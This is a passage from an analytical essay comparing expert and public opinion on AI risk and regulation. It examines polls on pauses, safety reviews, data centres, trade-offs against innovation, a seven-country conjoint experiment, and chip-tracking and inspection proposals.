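The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure expert opinion more precisely by asking for predictions that can later be checked against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make new forecasts every month. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed and size of the changes.

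In the first version of those results, the institute misdescribed what the answers to one question meant. The question asked panellists to predict how other people would judge the outcome. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error. Even specialists in forecasting can misreport the answers to their own survey questions when those questions are complicated.

Experts can also agree about AI's progress and still disagree about its consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, most of the disagreement among experts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from differences over how quickly it would arrive. More progress in AI therefore won't necessarily bring experts together, because they could see the same system and still expect different effects.

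### Whether the 2024 gap still holds

Three of the paired surveys date from the spring, summer and autumn of 2024, before several generations of much more capable models. The public's level of concern, at least, had barely changed a year later. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure for all adults had been 51% in August 2024 and 52% in summer 2023.

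Expert opinion is harder to bring up to date because the newer studies asked different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 that the same panel had first answered in the summer of 2025. This is a good way to find out whether panel members have changed their forecasts, but not whether they have changed their minds about policy, since an expert who expects enormous effects may want more regulation or less.

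The gap in enthusiasm has probably lasted. The public's concern was stable through mid-2025, and there is no sign in the newer expert studies that experts' hopes have collapsed. It is less certain that the two groups still have similar views on regulation, partly because Pew asked about it before the November 2024 election and the answers depend on what people expect from the government. President Trump has since revoked his predecessor's order on AI, so a respondent who wants the same rules as before may now have more reason to answer that the government won't go far enough. The employees' letter gives some reason to think company staff have become more willing to support restrictions, but it can't show a change without an earlier count of the same people.

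### Why experts are more hopeful

Part of the gap arises because three-quarters of Pew's experts were men, and men are more positive about AI than women in both groups. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have expected a good effect instead of 56%, which would narrow the 39-point gap by only six points. Half the experts were Asian, and Asian adults in the general public were also unusually positive, but only 31% of them expected a good effect. McClain and colleagues had too few Black or Hispanic experts for further comparisons.

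Personal stakes probably explain more. Three-quarters of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit them than harm them, compared with a quarter of the public. Experts were about as pessimistic as the public about software engineering, a field close to their own. Half of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs there, as did 48% of the public. But they were much less likely to expect fewer jobs overall (39% against 64%), and less likely to worry about job losses. Someone with a graduate degree in AI may reasonably expect to find other work if AI replaces programmers. A cashier has less reason to be confident, and almost three-quarters of both groups expected fewer cashiers.

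The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a more general explanation in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He drew on a study in which several groups ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths each activity was likely to cause in a year. Laypeople also gave weight to dread, which they felt towards dangers that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic or imposed on them, and to unfamiliarity, which was greatest for dangers that were new, hard to observe or slow to appear. They ranked X-rays far lower than the experts did, so they weren't simply more fearful.

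AI seems to have plenty of both qualities. It is new, few people understand how it works, employers and companies introduce it without asking, and some of its developers warn of extinction. Slovic's account therefore fits the public's wariness well, but it is less useful for explaining experts' confidence. Risk experts in his study could count deaths, but there are no such counts for AI systems that don't yet exist. An AI researcher who expects little harm is relying on judgement too, and the gap between medians of 5% and 25% shows how much those judgements vary.

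Earlier research on other technologies, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues review, suggests that scientists tend to be especially tolerant of risks from their own field. This could be because they understand the risks better, because their training teaches them to accept those risks, or because people who found the work frightening never entered the field. The students in the Georgia Tech sample were also less suspicious of technology in general and less averse to risk than the public, and these attitudes strongly predicted opinions of AI in the public sample. Learning more about AI would not remove this difference in attitudes to risk.

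#### Certainty and distance

Some sociologists expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than those one step away, a pattern Donald MacKenzie called the "certainty trough". A researcher who has watched an experiment fail for no obvious reason knows how shaky a result can be, while a manager who reads the summary may not. If the pattern applies to AI, executives and investors might speak about AI more confidently than the people who build it.

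O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support this idea. Their survey shows that researchers hold a wider range of views than the few famous scientists and executives who dominate public debate. But 4,260 people can hold different views without any of them being uncertain, and the survey had no comparison group of investors or managers. The high share of ambivalent scientists in Bao and colleagues' study fits the idea somewhat better, because those scientists each see both sides.

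The public was less sure than the experts. In the Pew survey, a third of adults didn't know whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. This is consistent with MacKenzie, who places the most certain group between the experts and the general public, but it means his idea doesn't support the claim that the public is overconfident.

### Whether the public is merely ignorant

Experts sometimes assume that people fear AI because they don't understand it, and there is some evidence that the public knows less about it. When Pew asked in August 2024, only a third of adults had ever used a chatbot, compared with nearly all experts. 27% of adults thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, whereas 79% of experts thought that people did. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, computing students strongly supported self-driving cars and medical diagnosis but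 were wary of autonomous weapons and predictive policing, which uses AI to decide where to send officers. The public's support varied much less from one use to another, even among people who had clearly paid attention to the survey.

Public concern about AI rose as awareness did, the opposite of what should have happened if ignorance caused the worry. The share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 40% in August 2024, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 51%. Nearly all of the increase in concern came in the first eight months, and concern then levelled off while awareness kept growing. These figures can't show that knowledge makes people more worried, because hearing a lot about AI might mean hearing a lot of bad news. But they do make it hard to argue that publicity alone will calm people down.

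Ignorance also doesn't explain why the two groups share so many worries. People who knew nothing about AI would be unlikely to pick the same top three harms as several thousand researchers. Experts are also sometimes more alarmed than the public. For example, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce jobs for truck drivers, compared with only 33% of adults.

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues provides a better test, because it measured both what people expected and what they wanted governments to do. The public and researchers made very similar forecasts. The public put the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 at 30%, and researchers put it at 25%. In a separate version of the question, both groups gave 2050 as the year by which such AI was as likely as not to exist. Yet they differed by 25 points over whether to regulate it immediately. Their forecasts were so close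 that correcting the public's wouldn't have closed that gap. The disagreement must have had another source, such as how dangerous people thought such AI would be. 59% of the public thought it would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, compared with 46% of researchers. That belief is partly factual, but no researcher has the evidence to settle it.

Experts want regulation about as much as everyone else, so wanting it isn't a sign of ignorance. But more information might change which rules people prefer. Someone who doesn't distinguish between medical AI and autonomous weapons may support one broad rule for both, where an expert would write two narrow ones.

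### Who distrusts the government more

The public looks more likely than technical people to fear a surveillance state, contrary to what the argument that monitoring would be easy to sell assumes. None of the teams asked both groups about chip registers or inspections of data centres, so this comparison rests on their answers about three things that might lie behind such a fear.

In the Pew survey, 62% of adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% of experts. About 70% of the public was highly concerned about the misuse of personal information, compared with about 60% of experts. In 2021, the Georgia Tech students were considerably less individualistic than the public, meaning they were more willing to let the government limit personal choices for the common good.

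Each of these results is indirect evidence. Someone may doubt that officials are competent to regulate AI but not fear that they will abuse their power. People who worry about their data may be thinking of hackers or advertisers. Confidence in the government also depends on who runs it. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government when President Biden was in office, and the gap may have reversed since.

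Experts' objections may also depend on who does the monitoring. Earlier surveys cited by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that AI experts, unlike the public, trusted scientific and international organisations more than their own governments to manage AI. An international inspectorate might therefore win support more easily from researchers than from voters. People who dismiss the surveillance objection as a technical person's worry would predict the opposite.

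## Which restrictions people support, and whether support survives costs

The surveys that compared experts with the public mostly asked about regulation in general, but legislators vote on specific measures, such as a compulsory safety review, a limit on data centres or a pause. Most Americans favour compulsory safety checks on powerful AI however pollsters ask the question. Support for a pause ranges from about an eighth of the public to more than two-thirds, depending mainly on which other options the poll offers.

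### From safety reviews to bans

The AI Policy Institute asked the most detailed questions about particular measures in its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, recruited from opt-in panels. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers fewer measures but uses a randomly recruited panel, and its researchers interviewed most respondents twice. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the wording and results of five national polls. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

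The figures for the most severe measures come from two organisations with political aims. Common Dreams reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

| Position | Share | Who answered, and when | Source |
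|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a formal review of advanced AI, as for new drugs, to a light touch | 68% | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Hendrix |
| Oppose new data centres in the United States | about two-thirds | adults, October 2026 | ABC News |
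| Oppose new data centres in their own area | 61% | 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Common Dreams |
| Superhuman AI should never be developed | 30% | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute |

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, majorities of both parties also wanted stricter regulation.

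Oddly, support hardly falls until the last row. A drug-style review would let companies keep building, while the bill would make them stop, yet both drew 68% support. Perhaps most voters would accept either, but pollsters asked about each measure separately, so nobody had to say which they preferred.

The Future of Life Institute's survey let people support every policy it offered, and some supported policies that conflict. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. More than a third must have supported both, which is consistent, since a country could pause first and then go slowly. But regulating AI in the same way as ordinary software, which companies release without anyone's approval, was more popular than the pause, so at least a quarter of adults must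 have supported both of those too.

Respondents who worked in AI were no more consistent. More of them supported heavy regulation than any other option, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few supported both.

Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may not want a law to restrict it. Most Americans do think it is advancing too fast, even when a survey lets them answer "not sure." The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February 2026, while 16% were not sure and 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly.

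The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards. Voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Only 16% wanted preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

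The institute has an interest in these results, but *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports similar attitudes from a 2025 Gallup survey. Gallup ran that survey with a very different partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which mainly wants to keep America technologically ahead. In the survey, 97% said AI safety should be subject to rules of some kind, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. Fewer wanted the government (48%) or the companies (37%) to do the testing. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

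#### Data centres

The share of adults who opposed building new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Opposition rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who answered both times, so the increase wasn't caused by a change in who took part.

The repeated interviews also help test whether people have real opinions on AI or make them up on the spot. The correlation between people's first and second answers about local data centres was 0.55, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation would still be 1 if everybody had become more hostile by the same amount, so many people must have moved by different amounts or answered partly at random.

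People's views on whether AI will be good for the country correlated at 0.64 over time. That is almost as stable as their reports of how often they use AI, which correlated at only 0.66. This is some evidence that the public has real views about AI in general, but it is little evidence of whether people have settled views on particular laws.

People may also believe that limiting data centres would save them money. In the spring interviews, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs and 14% expected a good one. Most other restrictions have drawbacks to weigh against their benefits, but a person who blames data centres for her electricity bill sees lower bills as a further benefit of limiting them. The popularity of such limits is therefore poor evidence that people would make sacrifices for safety.

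### Party and age

Until the summer of 2026, Democratic and Republican voters supported much the same restrictions on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review before release. The widest gap was over controls on exporting AI to adversaries, which 61% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported.

Opinion about AI's speed has since become more partisan. In a YouGov (2026) survey of adults around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By early October, the figures were 82% and 59% in a YouGov survey of registered voters that Hendrix reports. The gap grew from 5 points to 23, as the Democratic figure rose by 11 points and the Republican figure fell by 7. Some of the change may come from polling voters instead of all adults, and some from chance, but other polls that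 autumn also found wide gaps. The AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54%, and in a September poll by CBS News and YouGov, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow or stop AI development.

In between, President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats had begun to use this against him in the midterm campaign. Leicht's prediction that politicians would make AI part of their existing quarrels seems to be coming true. But most Republicans still told YouGov and AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

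The evidence on age is confusing, though younger people were more negative than older people in these three polls. In the AP-NORC survey, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Young adults were also the most likely to tell ABC News that AI is bad for society (65%, against 53% of people aged 40 and over). In the Annenberg survey, 70% of people under 30 opposed local data centres, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over.

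Other pollsters found the opposite. The AI Policy Institute reports that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Only half of those under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over wanted regulation to put protecting the public before promoting innovation.

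Fox drew its sample at random from a list of registered voters, so its result can't come from the bias that opt-in panels might have toward young people who like technology. The Annenberg figures also don't support the idea that many young people dislike AI without looking to the government for protection, since 74% of people under 30 said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of the oldest group. Until pollsters agree on the direction of the age gap, it is a poor basis for a political strategy.

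### Why support for a pause varies so much

Two polls in September 2026 found very different levels of support for pausing AI. Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters favoured a pause bill and 25% opposed it. Within about a week, the research firm Public First polled adults in six countries for Politico and found that between 45% and 51% supported a pause. In the United States, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

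News reports paraphrase both questions. According to Common Dreams, Data for Progress asked whether people supported a proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs. Public First asked people to choose between two positions. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll, describes one as pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough now, and the other as continuing development to gain significant benefits.

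The measures themselves differ. The bill's pause would end once a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Public First's pause, as paraphrased here, had no such end point and came with the claim that AI is already good enough. Someone who hopes AI will cure her illness but wants safety rules first could support the bill and reject Public First's option.

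The bill also contained a permanent ban on superintelligence, which might have raised or lowered support for the bill, but an older poll suggests that the ban made little difference. In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults whether they supported a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports 67% in favour and 16% against. That is almost the same level of support as for the bill, though Verasight's question didn't mention a permanent ban. Verasight attributed the idea of a pause to "some experts" and gave respondents no reason to continue development.

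Undecided people account for part of the difference. Only about 7% took no side in the Data for Progress poll, whereas 22% of Americans did in Public First's. Among people who chose a side, support was

$$\frac{68}{68+25} \approx 73\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{48}{48+31} \approx 61\%$$

which reduces a gap of 20 points to 12. Giving people a reason on each side may have made more of them unsure, or the two pollsters may have treated "don't know" differently.

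Whether a poll covers all adults or only voters matters less. Public First polled all adults, and 44% of 2024 Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause. The two groups were of similar size in the election, so support among 2024 voters was about 51%, only 3 points higher than among all adults.

The different questions explain most of the gap between the polls better than timing does. Public First interviewed people between 13 and 15 September, just as Trump was rejecting a slowdown, which might explain why only 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause when 63% of Republicans had supported the bill. But support was also 14 points lower among Harris voters than it had been among Democrats in the earlier poll, and Trump's opposition is unlikely to have turned Harris voters against a pause. To measure the effect of wording precisely, a pollster would have to give the two questions to random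 halves of the same sample.

#### The alternatives on offer

A comparison of all the pause questions suggests that support for a pause depends most on the alternative the question offers. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University and CBS both asked whether AI companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up. Hendrix reports that 30% chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll and 12% in CBS's. Only 14% chose the current pace in Quinnipiac's poll, compared with 37% in CBS's. Quinnipiac described stopping or slowing as lasting until the systems' "safety can be evaluated", so choosing the current pace in effect meant agreeing to go ahead without an evaluation. CBS asked only what companies should do about the speed of research and development.

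| Pause or ban | Alternative | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Oppose the bill | 68% | Common Dreams |
| Pause AI that outperforms humans until regulation is stronger | Oppose the idea | 67% | Verasight |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| Pause because AI is good enough now | Continue for significant benefits | 48% | The Blaze |
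| Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, keep the pace or speed up | 30% | Hendrix |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| Stop development | Slow down, keep the pace or speed up | 12% | Hendrix |

The AI Policy Institute's two rows can be compared directly because they come from one survey and concern the same temporary ban. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. These answers give a consistent order, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last, so most voters seem to have paid attention to what they were choosing.

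The institute also found that 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This statement is about AI "smarter than humans" rather than "more powerful than today's systems", but both statements forbid a kind of AI until somebody shows that it is safe. Advocates and opponents of such a ban could therefore cite the same survey to claim that either 82% or 21% of voters want it. People's tendency to agree with statements raises the higher figure, while the question behind the lower one offered a milder way to get the same safety.

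The institute found the same effect with local data centres. Voters preferred a ban to data centres without AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI would have to meet safety, security and other standards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the regulated data centre. The standards also included help for workers, such as retraining, so safety may not explain the shift.

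The institute says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with standards. This seems too strong, because those figures match a question that offered only a regulated data centre or an unregulated one. People who wanted neither could only answer that they weren't sure. In the question that also offered a ban, fewer than half chose the regulated data centre.

A pause bill might win majority support if the only alternative were to do nothing. If its opponents proposed compulsory safety testing instead, much of that majority would probably prefer the testing. Advocates of a pause might still welcome that outcome, since the threat of a popular pause could push the industry to accept stricter rules.

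### When safety has a cost

Most Americans choose safety when pollsters ask them to weigh it against innovation or staying ahead of other countries. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the United States than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said the opposite, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the Fox poll of May 2026, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% put innovation first. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

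Older polls that mentioned slower progress gave similar results. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% preferred speed despite the risk of mistakes. Vigers and Lall report that in the Gallup survey Levitz cited, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

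These polls asked people to choose between safety and American leadership or faster progress, and roughly three-quarters or more picked safety each time. Levitz argued that people want both safety and American leadership and haven't had to choose. The results are decent evidence that support survives the mention of slower progress or a smaller lead, but the choices were easier than they look. Hardly anybody is against developing AI "safely and responsibly", and a respondent could assume that a responsible America would stay ahead anyway. Gallup also asked about maintaining rules, which might appeal to people who don't want change.

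Support is lower when questions are more specific. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. At least 18% of respondents therefore put safety first without saying a slowdown would be good.

The campaign group Demand Progress commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, including 1,700 registered voters, in September 2025. According to the group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 79% of the voters said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Only 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The 22-point gap may not be due entirely to the prospect of slower progress, because the second question also mentioned government, which may have put off some people who liked the first idea.

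Support for putting safety first was much lower when people had to accept that another country would overtake theirs than when they only had to rank safety above leadership. Public First asked whether people would let their country fall behind in AI to put safety first. topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek report on the poll, says that 53% of people in Britain and Canada would. Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

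#### Slow down, but don't stop

The CBS poll of 2,051 adults is probably the fairest brief description of what Americans wanted in September 2026. It asked people to choose among four options for AI development, without arguing for any of them, and 43% chose to slow down, 37% to keep the current pace, 12% to stop and 7% to speed up. A majority wanted AI companies to do less than they were doing, but few wanted them to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people were optimistic about the scientific advances AI could bring and worried about jobs.

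Other surveys suggest that people would be most reluctant to lose AI's medical benefits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected a good effect (57%) than a bad one (16%). In the Future of Life Institute's survey, curing diseases was also the most popular reason for building AI as capable as human experts, with 83% calling it a good reason, compared with 60% for competing with other countries.

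Opponents of restrictions usually warn that China will win the AI race, but these figures suggest that warning about delayed cures would persuade more people. Most of the trade-off questions above asked people to weigh safety against speed, innovation or national leadership, so they may have tested support for safety against fairly weak counterarguments. A question about a new cancer drug arriving five years late would be a harder test.

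#### Whether people who use AI would give less up

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, argued that people's fear of AI had outpaced their experience with it. He pointed out, topontiki.gr reports, that in every country Public First polled except Spain, at least a third of people had rarely or never used AI. He expects their experience to catch up. If he is right, support for restrictions should be much weaker among heavy users, since they also have the most to lose from restrictions.

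Support for regulating AI is only a little weaker among people who use it heavily. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer interviews, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Opposition to local data centres was 60% among heavy users and 64% among non-users. Only 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Experience may make people like AI more, but there is little sign that it makes them want less oversight. Georgia Tech's computing students likewise combined enthusiasm for AI with support for regulating it.

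The survey also found that about a fifth of adults hadn't used AI in the past month, and another fifth had used it only once or twice. Higher prices for AI services would cost these people almost nothing, so a price rise might not bother many voters. Slower economic growth would affect nearly everybody, but few people could say how much it would cost them.

### An experiment in seven countries

Trade-off questions show which of two things people prefer, but not how much that preference matters when proposals differ in other ways. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. It used quotas to match each country's population on age, gender and education, rather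 than sampling at random.

Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

1. It put either innovation or safety first.
2. Either the government or technology companies would be in charge.
3. The rules would be either national or international.

These make eight possible proposals. Respondents compared them in pairs, choosing the one they preferred and rating both from 1 to 7. They did this for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced description of the risks and benefits in each area. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the order of the areas so that answers about one wouldn't consistently influence the next.

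Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They preferred government over companies, and international over national rules, by about 3 points each. On average, people in all seven countries agreed that AI needs regulation. Even proposals with the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

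A 12-point preference sounds small next to Fox's 61-point margin for protecting the public, but the two numbers measure different things. Over all pairs, safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. If the features varied independently and with equal odds, both proposals in half of the pairs had the same objective. Safety could not help either one in those pairs, so a safety proposal won half the time. If $q$ is the share of contests that safety won against innovation, then

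$$0.56 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.50 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times q$$

which gives $q = 0.62$. Safety therefore beat innovation in roughly 62% of direct contests, still a clear majority but well below the 73% to 80% in the American trade-off polls. The countries differ, and respondents in the experiment were also thinking about who would make the rules and at what level. An actual bill would make them think about such things too.

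#### Where the preference is weaker

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but this could have been due to chance. If Chinese people had no preference, a result at least that large would still turn up about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

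Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. It matters for proposals that need China's cooperation, such as Plan A, because the Chinese public has little influence over its government and may also put less pressure on it to choose safety.

The other two preferences varied more. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to technology companies as regulators, whereas Brazilians slightly preferred companies and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. People in every country except the two leading AI powers preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. An American politician who proposes an AI treaty can therefore expect the word "international"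 to make little difference to public support. The Fox poll of May 2026 also found American voters almost evenly split, with 51% wanting to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting the United States to act alone.

British opinion looks slightly more cautious than American opinion. In Public First's poll, support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, compared with 48% in the United States and 45% in Germany. Britain was also among the countries most supportive of regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Neither result suggests that Britons would accept a ban more readily than rules. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, which discusses a survey of nine European countries, describes a public that uses AI, sees its benefits and wants rules instead of bans.

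#### Who cares most about safety

People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Being on the left or the right made no difference. This fits the small party gaps in American polls before September 2026 and suggests that the wider gap since then reflects what party leaders were saying more than a deep ideological difference over AI.

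Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an elite, defined as highly educated, high-income people in professional or managerial jobs. The elite had a weaker preference for safety over innovation but a stronger preference for government over company control. These people weren't technical experts, so the result can't show what AI researchers want. It gives some support to Clark's 2023 impression that elites were less cautious than the public, though both groups in the experiment preferred safety.

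Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policy is out of step with the public, most of all in the United States, where the government emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market. The experiment supports this only for general priorities. "Safety first" described a proposal's purpose, and every politician who proposes an AI law will say it is safe. The experiment didn't vary whether a law would require a report, a licence or a pause, so it can't show how strict a law people would accept.

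It also didn't include a price. Researchers could add one as a fourth feature, with some proposals adding nothing to a household's monthly costs and others adding $5 or $20. If a $20 charge lowered a proposal's chance of winning by 12 points, it would cancel out the whole advantage of putting safety first. Researchers could also test a delay to new medicines and compare how much support the charge and the delay each remove. Respondents wouldn't have to pay the charge, so even this experiment would probably overstate what people would accept if they did.

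## Whether people accept monitoring, and of whom

Somebody has to check that companies obey a law that puts safety first, but few of the polls on restrictions asked who would do the checking or what they could inspect. If people accept monitoring as readily as its supporters suggest, support should be highest for tracking AI chips, which affects hardly anyone, and should fall as monitoring extends to developers, then chatbot users, and finally everyone.

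Majorities of American voters support checks on chip exporters and AI developers, and an even larger share of Canadians want chatbot companies to report some of their users to the authorities. In these polls, support doesn't fall steadily as monitoring moves from companies to individuals, but most Americans don't want the government to track the whole population. Pollsters seem to have asked least about chip registers and data centre inspections, which proposals such as Plan A depend on.

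### Chips and data centres

The closest thing to a poll on chip tracking is one about the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress. In June 2026, 60% of 1,023 likely voters supported the bill and 15% opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). By the institute's summary, companies that sell advanced AI chips abroad would have to build in security checks, and to report any evidence of diversion to banned countries or users. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that these checks might include regular location checks, in which a chip contacts a server. The institute's summary doesn't mention location, so the 60% may not reflect support for chips that report where they are.

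The bill also covers only exports. The same poll found that 66% supported a bill to give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and 63% supported one to make allies match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The three bills work quite differently, and they probably drew similar support because they all aim to keep technology away from rivals. Republicans supported each bill more than Democrats did. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, also concluded that voters see advanced chips mainly as a national security issue.

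That attitude helps an export rule more than it helps a register of every advanced chip in the United States. It could hurt Plan A, since voters who want to keep chips away from China may not want Chinese auditors counting American ones.

Some security specialists object to the Chip Security Act on technical grounds rather than for fear of a surveillance state. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that the required mechanisms could give hackers a new way in, and that location checks would be unreliable on a large scale. A quarter of the voters in the poll took no side on the bill, and many of its supporters had probably never heard this argument, so a serious campaign against it might reduce the 60% support.

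Pollsters have asked even less about know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, a poll of 1,053 people probably from May 2024, asked whether Congress should restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing. After reading arguments on both sides, 61% said yes, 10% said no and 30% didn't know. Cloud companies would need some kind of identity check to enforce such a restriction, but the question didn't mention one, and respondents may not have thought of it.

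The same survey bears on one of Plan A's more controversial features, the end of new open-weight models. Only 15% of respondents wanted developers to open-source powerful AI models, 56% didn't, and 29% didn't know. Most AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey took the opposite view. This is one of the clearest cases where the public might easily accept a rule that technical people would resist, though the public survey's question described the danger vividly, using biological weapons as an example.

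#### Inspectors and off switches

Pollsters don't appear to have asked whether foreign inspectors should be allowed into American data centres, but they have asked about nuclear arms control. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that 79% of 2,509 adults favoured arms control treaties with Russia that limit both countries' weapons and require "extensive inspections and information sharing". Democrats and Republicans supported them about equally. So most Americans will accept inspectors from a hostile country when the treaty also restrains that country.

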